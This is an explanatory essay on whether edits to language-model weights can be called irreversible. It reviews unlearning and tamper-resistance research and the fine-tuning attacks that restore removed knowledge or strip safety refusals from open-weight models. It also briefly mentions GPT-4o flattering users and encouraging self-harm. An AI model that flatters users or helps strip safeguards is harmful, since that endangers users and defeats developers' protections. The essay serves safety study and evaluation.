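# What evidence could justify calling a change to a language model's weights irreversible

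## Weight changes that are meant to last

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that does a long series of calculations on text to predict what comes next. Its weights are the numbers in those calculations that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights for the larger of two models that anyone can download. They fit in a 60.8 GiB file, small enough for a memory stick.

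Developers and researchers sometimes change a finished model's weights to remove knowledge that would help somebody build a biological weapon, a private person's details, or a tendency to give illegal advice. Some of them describe the result as lasting or permanent. It is unclear what evidence could justify that description, because the procedure that changed the weights can change them again.

### How training changes weights

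A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is a number for how badly these predictions fit real text, usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights slightly the other way:

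$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each update, or step. A step usually draws on a batch of several passages at once. Most real training uses a refinement of this rule. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained some of their models further on Wikipedia text with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 33,000 tokens per step. One step of that size barely changes a model, but thousands of them can change it a good deal.

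Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous general collection of text, trillions of tokens in the case of gpt-oss. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of data, by the same rule. That rule applies equally to removal and restoration. If a developer raises the loss on some text, the model gets worse at predicting it, but somebody can later make the model better at it again by lowering the loss on the same text.

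Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A network holds most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it, built as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, like those in OpenAI's GPT-3, a rank-2 correction takes about 49,000 numbers instead of 151 million. Across all of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues trained up to 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does and got results at least as good.

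LoRA lets people change a large model with little compute, whether to add a safeguard or undo one. The change is also perfectly reversible, because subtracting $BA$ restores $W_0$. A developer who releases a safeguard as a separate LoRA correction therefore also releases the unprotected model.

### Three edits and a standard for judging them

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. In the TOFU benchmark, as *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes it, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, try to make it unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a model that never trained on those authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them before fine-tuning.

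The data whose influence should go is the forget set, and the data whose influence should stay is the retain set. With these two terms Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, state the strictest form of the goal. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different sets of weights. Unlearning is exact if the weights it produces have the same probability distribution as the weights that training on the retain set alone would produce. Agreement on some finite list of prompts does not meet that definition. Most practical methods are approximate, and many of them minimise a weighted sum of two terms,

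$$\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}},$$

where the retain term is the ordinary loss on the retain set. In the simplest version the forget term is the ordinary loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so that training makes the model worse there. The retain term protects utility, meaning the model's performance on everything it is supposed to keep.

Refusal training aims only to make a model decline harmful requests, not to remove the knowledge needed to answer them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that their predictions differed most in the first few tokens of a reply, where phrases such as "I cannot" appear. Forcing the models without safety training to open with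 a refusal phrase also made them considerably harder to misuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work in which training after pretraining altered a model's internal signal for refusal but kept its representations of knowledge. On this evidence, a refusal is a poor indicator of whether the answer is still in the weights.

A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that developers train into a model's weights, intending it to survive later changes to those weights. Suppose a model already declines to write malware. The developer might train it further against simulated attempts to fine-tune the refusals away, as in a 2024 method named TAR, until those attempts fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical hope is to make harmful fine-tuning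 sufficiently onerous. If this is right, "irreversible" is the wrong word for these methods, and it is more useful to claim that the safeguards are hard to remove.

A developer can also leave the data out of pretraining, so that there is nothing to remove later. The resulting model sets a standard for edits, because a model that has successfully unlearned a subject should resemble one that was never trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues built such models by filtering biology text out of the training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data for gpt-oss, which also received refusal training. The standard depends on how well the filter works, however, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's filtering proved ineffective.

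Retraining a model without the offending data would remove that data's influence, but it takes so much computation that people edit models instead. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and no provider will repeat that for each deletion request.

### WMDP-Bio, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

TOFU works because every sentence in its forget set is known. The sources of dangerous knowledge are harder to trace. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or capability may come from records that nobody can identify, and that a convenient forget set can omit some of them. Researchers also need a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it.

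The usual test is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and experts screened out sensitive items. A typical question concerns which viral vector used in gene therapy carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues kept 122 questions they judged too sensitive to publish. They found that two models scored about the same on these as on the public test, both before and after unlearning.

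Their own unlearning method, CUT, acts on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while making a prediction. On text from the forget set, the biology papers on which the test questions were based, CUT pushes the activations in a direction that represents a novice's lack of expertise. On text from the retain set, it penalises any departure from the original activations. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers for the retain set, but CUT worked better with Wikipedia text. They chose text very different from the forget set so that the model would not relearn what it was supposed to lose, a small early sign that related text can readily counteract an edit.

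CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Li and colleagues checked utility with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and the average score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, the college biology score barely changed, but the score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the edit also removed harmless knowledge closely related to its target.

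WMDP-Bio scores just above 25% are hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% without using any biology, so they tested their models on subsets of questions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts. A score near 25% shows only that the model fails to choose the right answers in this format. Li and colleagues note that a model may hold more knowledge than its outputs reveal.

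### Why it matters whether a change lasts

Permanence is most needed when a developer publishes the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it runs on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because OpenAI cannot recall those copies. On release, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models and that it would have no means to add protections or revoke access. An attacker may therefore be able to reverse a safeguard in weights that OpenAI cannot withdraw.

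Open-weight releases are now routine. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, and its own comparison lists Mistral Large 4 and several others as open-weight rivals. Customers can download Ergo, run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Such customisation commonly means fine-tuning, so ordinary use of an open-weight model also tests whether its safeguards last. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning with no harmful purpose was enough to bring out harmful behaviour.

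Privacy law is another reason to make some weight changes last. The European Union's data-protection regulation and California's privacy act give people rights to have their data deleted, and a person who invokes such a right wants the data to stay gone after the test is over. Xu and colleagues therefore treat persistence, which means that the data's influence remains absent after later updates, as a separate kind of evidence from success immediately after the edit.

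Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that providers should give users evidence of deletion, and propose a way to measure it. They compute how much unlearning has lowered the probability that the model gives to the deleted text, and check whether that drop separates deleted data from retained data. But a provider can manufacture this signal, because their method trains the model to widen the gap between the two. In their full system, the original model still drafts every answer, and a filter rejects drafts that depend on the deleted data. A provider could therefore pass the audit while still running the original weights, from which the user wanted the data removed.

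Keeping a model in-house does not remove the problem either, because many providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online interface. But the provider can repeat the unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service, which it cannot do for a copy on someone else's computer. Li and colleagues intended CUT partly for this use.

Claims of permanence often go further than the tests behind them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) promises to "sever all recovery paths" to a fact, but those paths are chains of reasoning from related facts that the model still holds, and don't include further training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that existing methods mainly suppress the particular sentences used for unlearning and have limited effect on paraphrases of the same claim. Li and colleagues report in an appendix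 that they applied CUT to another model, Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned that model on cybersecurity text, and its score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP recovered.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) review 187 works on machine forgetting and conclude that the quality of forgetting depends on how easily a model relearns, as well as on how it performs now. Even if a test shows that the knowledge or behaviour is gone, a claim of irreversibility also needs evidence that further training could not bring it back.

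## What "irreversible" can mean

No change to a model's weights is irreversible in the absolute sense. Anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can restore them, however thorough the edit was. Someone without a copy can still gather the data, pay for the computation and train a new model with the same capability. For this reason, Proud and Fram (2026) accept in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that no intervention on the weights makes recovery impossible.

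An edit can be irreversible in the absolute sense if we consider only the edited file. If many different originals would have led to the same edited weights, no calculation on those weights alone can determine which original it was. Setting every weight to zero has this effect. But a model gets its knowledge from text, which is usually still available in libraries and on the internet, so the knowledge may be easy to teach again even if the original weights are permanently lost.

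So a claim of irreversibility has to specify who might reverse the change, how much they can spend, and what counts as success. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) does this for models that an attacker trains on harmful data after release. The defender sets a threshold, the highest acceptable score on some measure of harmfulness. A model has strong resistance if no number of training steps takes it over the threshold, and weak resistance if crossing it takes at least a stated number of steps, preferably more than the attacker can afford. Even strong resistance depends on the attacker's budget, because the paper assumes an attacker who cannot pay to train a language model from scratch.

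Weak resistance is the more realistic aim. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a defence called BECON against fine-tuning on harmful instructions, using a range of learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. BECON helped across much of that range, but harmfulness rose at a learning rate of 0.00005 and after 20 passes, so the paper claims only that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning.

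Proud and Fram write the whole claim as two inequalities. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones, and with the symbols for the limits changed, they are

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \delta, \qquad \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le s.$$

The left-hand condition limits how much the change can damage what the model should keep. In the right-hand condition, $a$ ranges over all attacks within a budget $B$, $f$ ranges over the ways of asking a question, $M_f$ is the score on the removed capability, and "cast" is the rounding applied when a developer saves the weights in a compact format. Because the condition uses a maximum, the claim fails if any combination of attack and question format gives a score above $s$.

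The question format matters even when nobody attacks the weights. Proud and Fram tried to remove geography facts from two Qwen3 models with RMU, a method closely related to CUT that pushes activations on the forget set towards a random direction. Their deepest edits cut the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%. But when they asked the same edited models a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the models preferred the true answer for every fact tested. These edits also did too much damage elsewhere, so they failed both conditions.

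### Four things that pass for reversal

People may say a change "has been reversed" when the old weights are restored, the old behaviour returns, the model relearns the knowledge the edit targeted, or someone puts that knowledge in the prompt. These events have different causes, and not all of them are evidence that the edit was reversible.

The simplest ways to restore the old weights are to load a backup or, if the edit is a separate LoRA correction, to subtract it. Rounding can also restore them by accident. Developers usually train in a high-precision number format and release the result in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. As Proud and Fram explain, a weight returns to its old value if the edit moved it by less than half the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers, or roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. A weight of 0.0123 has to move by about 0.00003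 for its bf16 value to change. When they made gentle edits to Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl, a programming language, the model's probability for correct programs fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the high-precision model as in the saved bf16 copies. Rounding of the stored weights may not explain the whole difference, since the arithmetic also changed. A developer who tests only the high-precision model may therefore release a file in which part of the edit is missing.

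Rounding can erase the gains from a recovery attack in the same way. In one attack with a very low learning rate, 82% of the regained Perl ability disappeared in 16-bit evaluation. Attacks with a learning rate at least ten times higher kept nearly all of their gains, so rounding is no defence.

A model can regain its old behaviour without regaining its old weights, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use function-preserving rescaling, which changes the weights and how further training proceeds but leaves every output the same. A recovered model may therefore behave identically to the original while having very different weights. Sometimes, though, the weights do move back towards their earlier values. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with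 Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased logical clauses from small networks and then fine-tuned the networks on unrelated clauses. Nearly all of the resulting movement in the weights lay along the line of the erasure, and it largely reversed the erasure.

If a model learns removed knowledge again from new data, the edit has not been reversed, but the result can look the same from outside. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models from scratch on web text after filtering out the documents that a classifier rated most medical. The largest model, with about a billion weights, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. A model could therefore relearn knowledge just as quickly after an edit that left no trace of it.

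Comparing an edited model with one that never had the data can help separate old knowledge from new learning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites a definition of tamper resistance that requires the edited model to do no better on the forgotten material than a model retrained without it, after both receive the same fine-tuning. This is a sensible test of whether an edit removed something. It doesn't settle whether the edit protects anybody, because a capability is just as useful to an attacker if the model learned it during fine-tuning as if the model remembered it.

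Finally, a user can supply the knowledge in the prompt without changing the weights. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model can behave as if it knew a forgotten fact once the prompt contains it, so even exact unlearning cannot stop a model from using impermissible knowledge, and content filters remain necessary. This is a good reason not to rely on unlearning alone, but it isn't evidence that the unlearning failed. People who paste a document into a prompt expect the model to answer questions about it, and *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) counts it as a defect that existing unlearning methods cut the performance of one small model, Gemma-2B-IT, on such questions by between 15.5% and 100%. But if a prompt that doesn't contain the answer can still elicit it, the knowledge was still in the weights.

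### Three hard cases

Setting all of a model's weights to zero would destroy all its capabilities, and a little fine-tuning would not restore any of them, including the dangerous knowledge. This edit would be ideal under a definition based only on the removed capability, so Proud and Fram also limit damage to the rest of the model. In their Perl experiments, they allowed the pass rates for Python and Bash, two other programming languages, to fall by less than 10 percentage points each.

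*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* has a similar condition and adds an optional one, that the model should still learn harmless tasks at about the normal speed. This is optional because a model that cannot learn anything does resist attack. However, a failed attack is hard to interpret without the optional condition. If an edited model also cannot learn a harmless new subject, its failure to relearn the forbidden one is not evidence that the edit removed that subject specifically.

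An edit that is hard to reverse may still protect no one if the original weights are public. A developer might release a model, find a dangerous capability, and then publish an edited version that withstands all known fine-tuning attacks. The developer's claim about the edited version may be true, but an attacker can download the original instead. The developer cannot recall it, just as OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss. A threat model, meaning a description of what the attacker can access, knows, may do and wants, should therefore specify whether the attacker has the original or a closely related model.

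When a model stays on its provider's own computers, the provider could still undo a change to the weights by restoring a backup, and no test of the edited weights can show whether it will.

The remaining case involves no attacker. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity material from research papers and regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. They regained more when the new data overlapped more with the data used for unlearning. The family of "attacks" in the definition therefore has to include ordinary customisation as well as hostile acts.

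Fine-tuning on harmless data can also help test the edit. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses fine-tuning data that share no examples with the target data, and a model retrained without the forget set should ideally not recover the target after this fine-tuning. If the edited model recovers the target but the retrained model does not, the edited model is unlikely to have learned it from the fine-tuning data.

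In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on a method named JensUn, which they say in the subtitle produces "almost irreversible forgetting". JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea" to the questions in a forget set, which in these tests held 100 questions about little-known historical topics such as the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question about it. By that standard, the original Llama model answered 76% of the questions. After 400 steps of JensUn it answered 1%, and after fine-tuning on either unrelated data or the retain set it answered 3%. When they used only 200 steps of JensUn, fine-tuning on the retain set brought the score back up to 23%.

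In another test, the attacker had part of the forget set. After the model was fine-tuned on the questions for two of the five topics, its accuracy on the other three was 5% at 200 steps and 15% at 1,000. Holding three topics back was the right design, because a model can learn the answers it is trained on even if it had lost them before. The results are good, and "almost irreversible" is a fair summary of how JensUn fared against harmless data. But lengthening the attack was enough to raise accuracy from 5% to 15%, and "almost irreversible" doesn't specify how long the attack lasted.

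### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define reversibility through two performance drops. Let $E(\theta, T)$ be a model's performance on a set of tasks $T$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights at the start, after unlearning, and after a later phase of relearning. Then

$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_u,T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_r,T).$$

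Both drops are measured from the original model. Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget set is close to zero, and irreversible if $\Delta_r$ stays large. The relearning phase is deliberately short. It uses no more data than the forget set contained, and that data comes from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text.

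The two distinctions give four regimes. The table has an example of each, showing the accuracy of Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

| Regime | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Relearning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% | Forget set |
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | 78.9% → 71.6% → 71.2% | 65.5% → 59.4% → 59.4% | Forget set |
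| Irreversible, catastrophic | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% | Forget set |
| "Seemingly" irreversible, non-catastrophic | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% | Half of the retain set |

Both catastrophic examples come from gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and does nothing to protect the model's other knowledge. Xu and colleagues applied it for 100 removal requests in a row, on computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the model seemed to have lost nearly everything, but relearning restored it, and accuracy on the forget set ended slightly above where it began. At a learning rate six times higher, relearning did not reverse the collapse in this test. That is the only run here that can clearly be called irreversible, and it wrecked the model. Measurements of the network's internal activity distinguished the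 two runs before any relearning, while accuracy was near the floor in both.

The definition doesn't put numbers on "close to zero" and "large", and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact thresholds are hard to set. This leads to odd classifications. They cite the run in the table's second row, which used a gentler unlearning method called NPO, as an example of mild and easily recovered forgetting. Yet after relearning, its forget accuracy was 7.7 points below the original and marginally lower than before relearning started, so by this measure the run showed no recovery.

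Whether a change counts as irreversible depends on the attack as much as on the model. Xu and colleagues tried several ways to recover knowledge from a version of Yi-6B whose accuracy on the forget set had dropped to 0% after gradient ascent. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or below when they compressed the weights to 4 bits, reworded the questions, added a jailbreak prompt or showed the model five examples from the forget set. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to about 78%.

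Data equal in size to a tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67.3% when it came from the forget set, but only to 0.05% when it came from the retain set. Ten times as much retain data restored accuracy to 75.9%, and the same amount of unrelated data restored it to 65.7%. Whether the change counts as irreversible would therefore depend on how much retain data someone has.

That matters for the "seemingly irreversible" case, which involved 50 removal requests and used WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights that most influence the forget set. Relearning on half of the retain set recovered 9.1 of the 41.1 points lost, or about 22%. In a second run with a higher learning rate, forget accuracy fell to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Neither attack used any examples from the forget set. In the main experiments, however, Xu and colleagues found that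 as little as a tenth of the forget set restored performance, and they report no such test for the WAGLE models.

Whether leaving out the forget set is reasonable depends on the purpose. If the aim is to protect private details, an attacker who already has all the deleted records gains little by teaching them to a model. A fair test would train the model on some of the records and ask it about the others, much as Singh and colleagues did with their historical topics. But an attacker who wants to restore dangerous biology knowledge can probably find relevant papers, so a test without any of them omits the most obvious attack.

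The evidence that the forgetting was targeted and complete is also weak. Retain accuracy fell by 9.6 points, a lot for targeted forgetting, and the model still had 37.8% accuracy on the forget set, so some knowledge remained. The results support "irreversible" only in the narrow sense that one short round of fine-tuning on other data did not undo most of the drop in forget-set accuracy. Xu and colleagues themselves write "seemingly" and say that permanent, targeted unlearning without side effects remains an open problem.

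### Recovery time

A yes-or-no label throws away the most useful part of such results, which is how long the recovery took. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time for this purpose. Let $\theta$ be the released weights, $L_D$ the average loss on the target data $D$, and $\epsilon$ the level of loss at which the attacker has succeeded. An attack $A$ specifies which weights to train, the update rule, the size of the steps and how to draw the batches. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ updates, the recovery time is

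$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : \mathbb{E}_A[L_D(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\},$$

and it is infinite if the loss never gets that low. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_A$ stands for the average over the attack's random choices, such as the order of the data. An attacker who can repeat the attack and keep the luckiest run may do better than this average.

Rosati and colleagues give an example of a model with a single weight. Its output is that weight, and its loss is half the squared distance from the right answer. Each update with learning rate $\gamma$ multiplies the loss by $(1-\gamma)^2$. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5 and an attack succeeds when the loss falls to 0.005. If only the learning rate changes, recovery takes 230 updates at 0.01, 22 at 0.1 and 4 at 0.5. A defender who reported only the slowest attack could make the model look more than fifty times as resistant as it is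 to the fastest.

A claim about the model therefore has to cover a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$, and the number that matters is the recovery time of the fastest member:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A).$$

A change is irreversible within a budget of $N$ updates if $\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) > N$, meaning that every attack in the family needs more than $N$ updates while the model keeps its other abilities within a stated tolerance. Adding attacks to the family can lower the recovery time but never raise it, so the same claim is stronger for a wider family. Strong resistance is the special case of infinite recovery time. The label in Xu and colleagues' scheme corresponds roughly to a family of one attack with a fixed budget.

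The number of updates only roughly measures how much computation an attacker uses, because an update can process few tokens or many, and the attacker may also prepare the weights before training starts. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates after such preparation, and say that a claim about computation must state the amount used for preparation separately.

Glarou and Jaggi count fine-tuning tokens instead. They put the minimum over attacks into practice by trying several learning rates and schedules for each model and reporting the fastest. Their method filtered medical text out of the training data and, once every 50 steps of pretraining, took a step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. For a model with about a billion weights, this increased the data needed to match the unfiltered model on medical papers about twentyfold, from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million.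 That total is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model.

The best attack found used 2.09 million tokens, but a better one might need fewer, so a measured recovery time is only an upper limit on the true minimum. A claim of irreversibility needs a lower limit, and failed attacks cannot establish one without some reason to think that untried attacks would do no better.

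## Suppressed or removed: what recovery by fine-tuning shows

An edit can stop a model from giving an answer by removing the knowledge from the weights, or by suppressing it while leaving it in the weights. Someone who undoes a suppression may obtain facts they didn't know. If the knowledge was removed, they have to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model again.

Fine-tuning an edited model on the entire forget set doesn't show whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed, because the model would learn the answers either way. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning on some of the facts that should be gone and testing the model on others that couldn't be inferred from them. When the knowledge came from pretraining and the edit had left the model useful, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of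 the original accuracy on the test facts.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the training text said so. If an unlearning method removes this fact completely, the weights it produces should be the same in both cases, apart from the chance variation in any training run. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

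$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the edited model on most of the facts.
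4. Ask the model about the rest.

If the method only suppressed the answers, fine-tuning the model on some of them may lift the suppression in general, and the model should then give the other answers again too.

They ran the experiment on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, using four sets of questions. The first asked for the years of major twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain. The second came from MMLU, with the training and test questions drawn from different groups of subjects. The third was a pruned version of WMDP. The fourth used invented people with random birth years, which the model had to learn by fine-tuning because no real text contains them. For each set, they trained on 628 questions and tested on another 157.

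The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test. For each attack they tried six learning rates and up to six passes through the data, and kept the best result. They then calculated

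$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{edited model's accuracy on the test facts after fine-tuning}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the test facts after fine-tuning}}.$$

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because random guessing earns 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the edited model would have recovered to a score of about 70%. Counting only the points above 25%, it would still have recovered about 83% of the original score.

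On the questions about years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the forget set. In a post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger concludes that current unlearning is much closer to refusal training than to removal.

They also checked that the test could detect a known case of suppression. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep was 82%. Fine-tuning quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays from 35%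 to 83%.

### Does recovery show that the knowledge was there?

According to the argument that recovery shows suppression, fine-tuning can only have made the model more likely to answer, because nobody could guess the tested facts from the training facts. The knowledge behind the answers must therefore already have been in the weights.

Information theory makes the middle step precise. Let $\theta_u$ be the edited weights, $T$ the training facts and $Y$ the answer to a question in the test. The attacker works only with $\theta_u$ and $T$, so the attacked model cannot reveal more about $Y$ than those two reveal together:

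$$I(\text{attacked model}; Y) \;\le\; I(T; Y) + I(\theta_u; Y \mid T).$$

If the training facts reveal nothing about $Y$, the first term on the right is zero, so any success beyond guessing must come from the second term, the information that the edited weights add. This argument does not depend on how fine-tuning works.

Deeb and Roger checked this for the random birthdays by running the attack on a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score was 31.2%. That is close to guessing, since chance alone typically moves a score on 157 questions by three or four points and they kept the best of several runs. They had no such model for the knowledge from pretraining, because Llama 3 had already been trained on facts such as those about King Juan Carlos. Instead, they relied on choosing facts with little in common. For WMDP, this meant keeping only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity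 questions. Two of the original questions, for example, are about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and use almost the same words.

An attacker who trains a model on hundreds of multiple-choice questions may also teach it to choose the longest answer, a trick with which O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on WMDP-Bio. This could inflate the recovery rate but is unlikely to explain it. A model using this trick alone would reach a recovery rate of 88% only if the original model scored about 52% or less. The trick also doesn't work on the questions about years, because all four options are years, and the results on those questions were similar.

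The hardest thing to rule out is that the model derives the answer from knowledge it was supposed to keep. *When Forgotten Facts Return* measured this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities such as people and places. A model of such a graph represents each entity by a row of numbers and uses these rows to score how plausible a link is. Since facts in a graph help to predict one another, even a model retrained without the forgotten facts regained some of them when it trained further on other links. The paper therefore subtracts the retrained model's gain. With $M$ for how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts, $\theta_g$ for the retrained model and a prime for the weights after further training,

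$$\text{leakage} = \big[M(\theta_u') - M(\theta_u)\big] - \big[M(\theta_g') - M(\theta_g)\big].$$

In one test, a model edited with GraphDPO initially ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. After both models were trained further on links that included none of the forgotten facts, the GraphDPO model's gain exceeded the retrained model's by about as much as GraphDPO had originally removed. Derivation therefore accounted for only part of the recovery.

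A reader of Roger's post raised a different objection. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, so that training on a little related text could restore the rest. This cannot work for a random birthday unless the hole depends on the date, in which case the weights still contain the date. It is more plausible for a fictional world, where many facts follow from others. Someone pointed out in reply that removal would offer little protection anyway if the knowledge were this easy to restore.

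### Recovery without the forgotten material

Hu, Fu and colleagues had shown a few months earlier, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), that much less than four fifths of the forget set can be enough for an attacker. They taught a small model, Phi-1.5, about TOFU's invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the titles of the other books. After 30 steps, the success rate was 40%. The same fine-tuning gave a success rate of 0% on a Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU, so the titles cannot have come from the new text.

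With longer training, the attack's success rate fell to 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60. For one author, the model gave the right title, "Le Petit Sultan", after 30 steps, but after 48 it gave a variation on the title in the fine-tuning text. A tester who checked only the end of a long run would have underestimated how much the attack could recover.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on public information after unlearning the WMDP material. They generated general background text about the subjects of 15 test questions, used another model to filter out any answers, and fine-tuned on what was left. GPT-4 graded the model's free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 5.9 before unlearning, 1.7 after unlearning by gradient ascent with LoRA, and 5.2 after fine-tuning on the background text. This is closer to a real attack than the TOFU experiment, but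 it is weaker evidence that the knowledge was still there after unlearning. Without a matching control, a version of Zephyr-7B never trained on the biology, it is hard to know how much the model learned from the background text.

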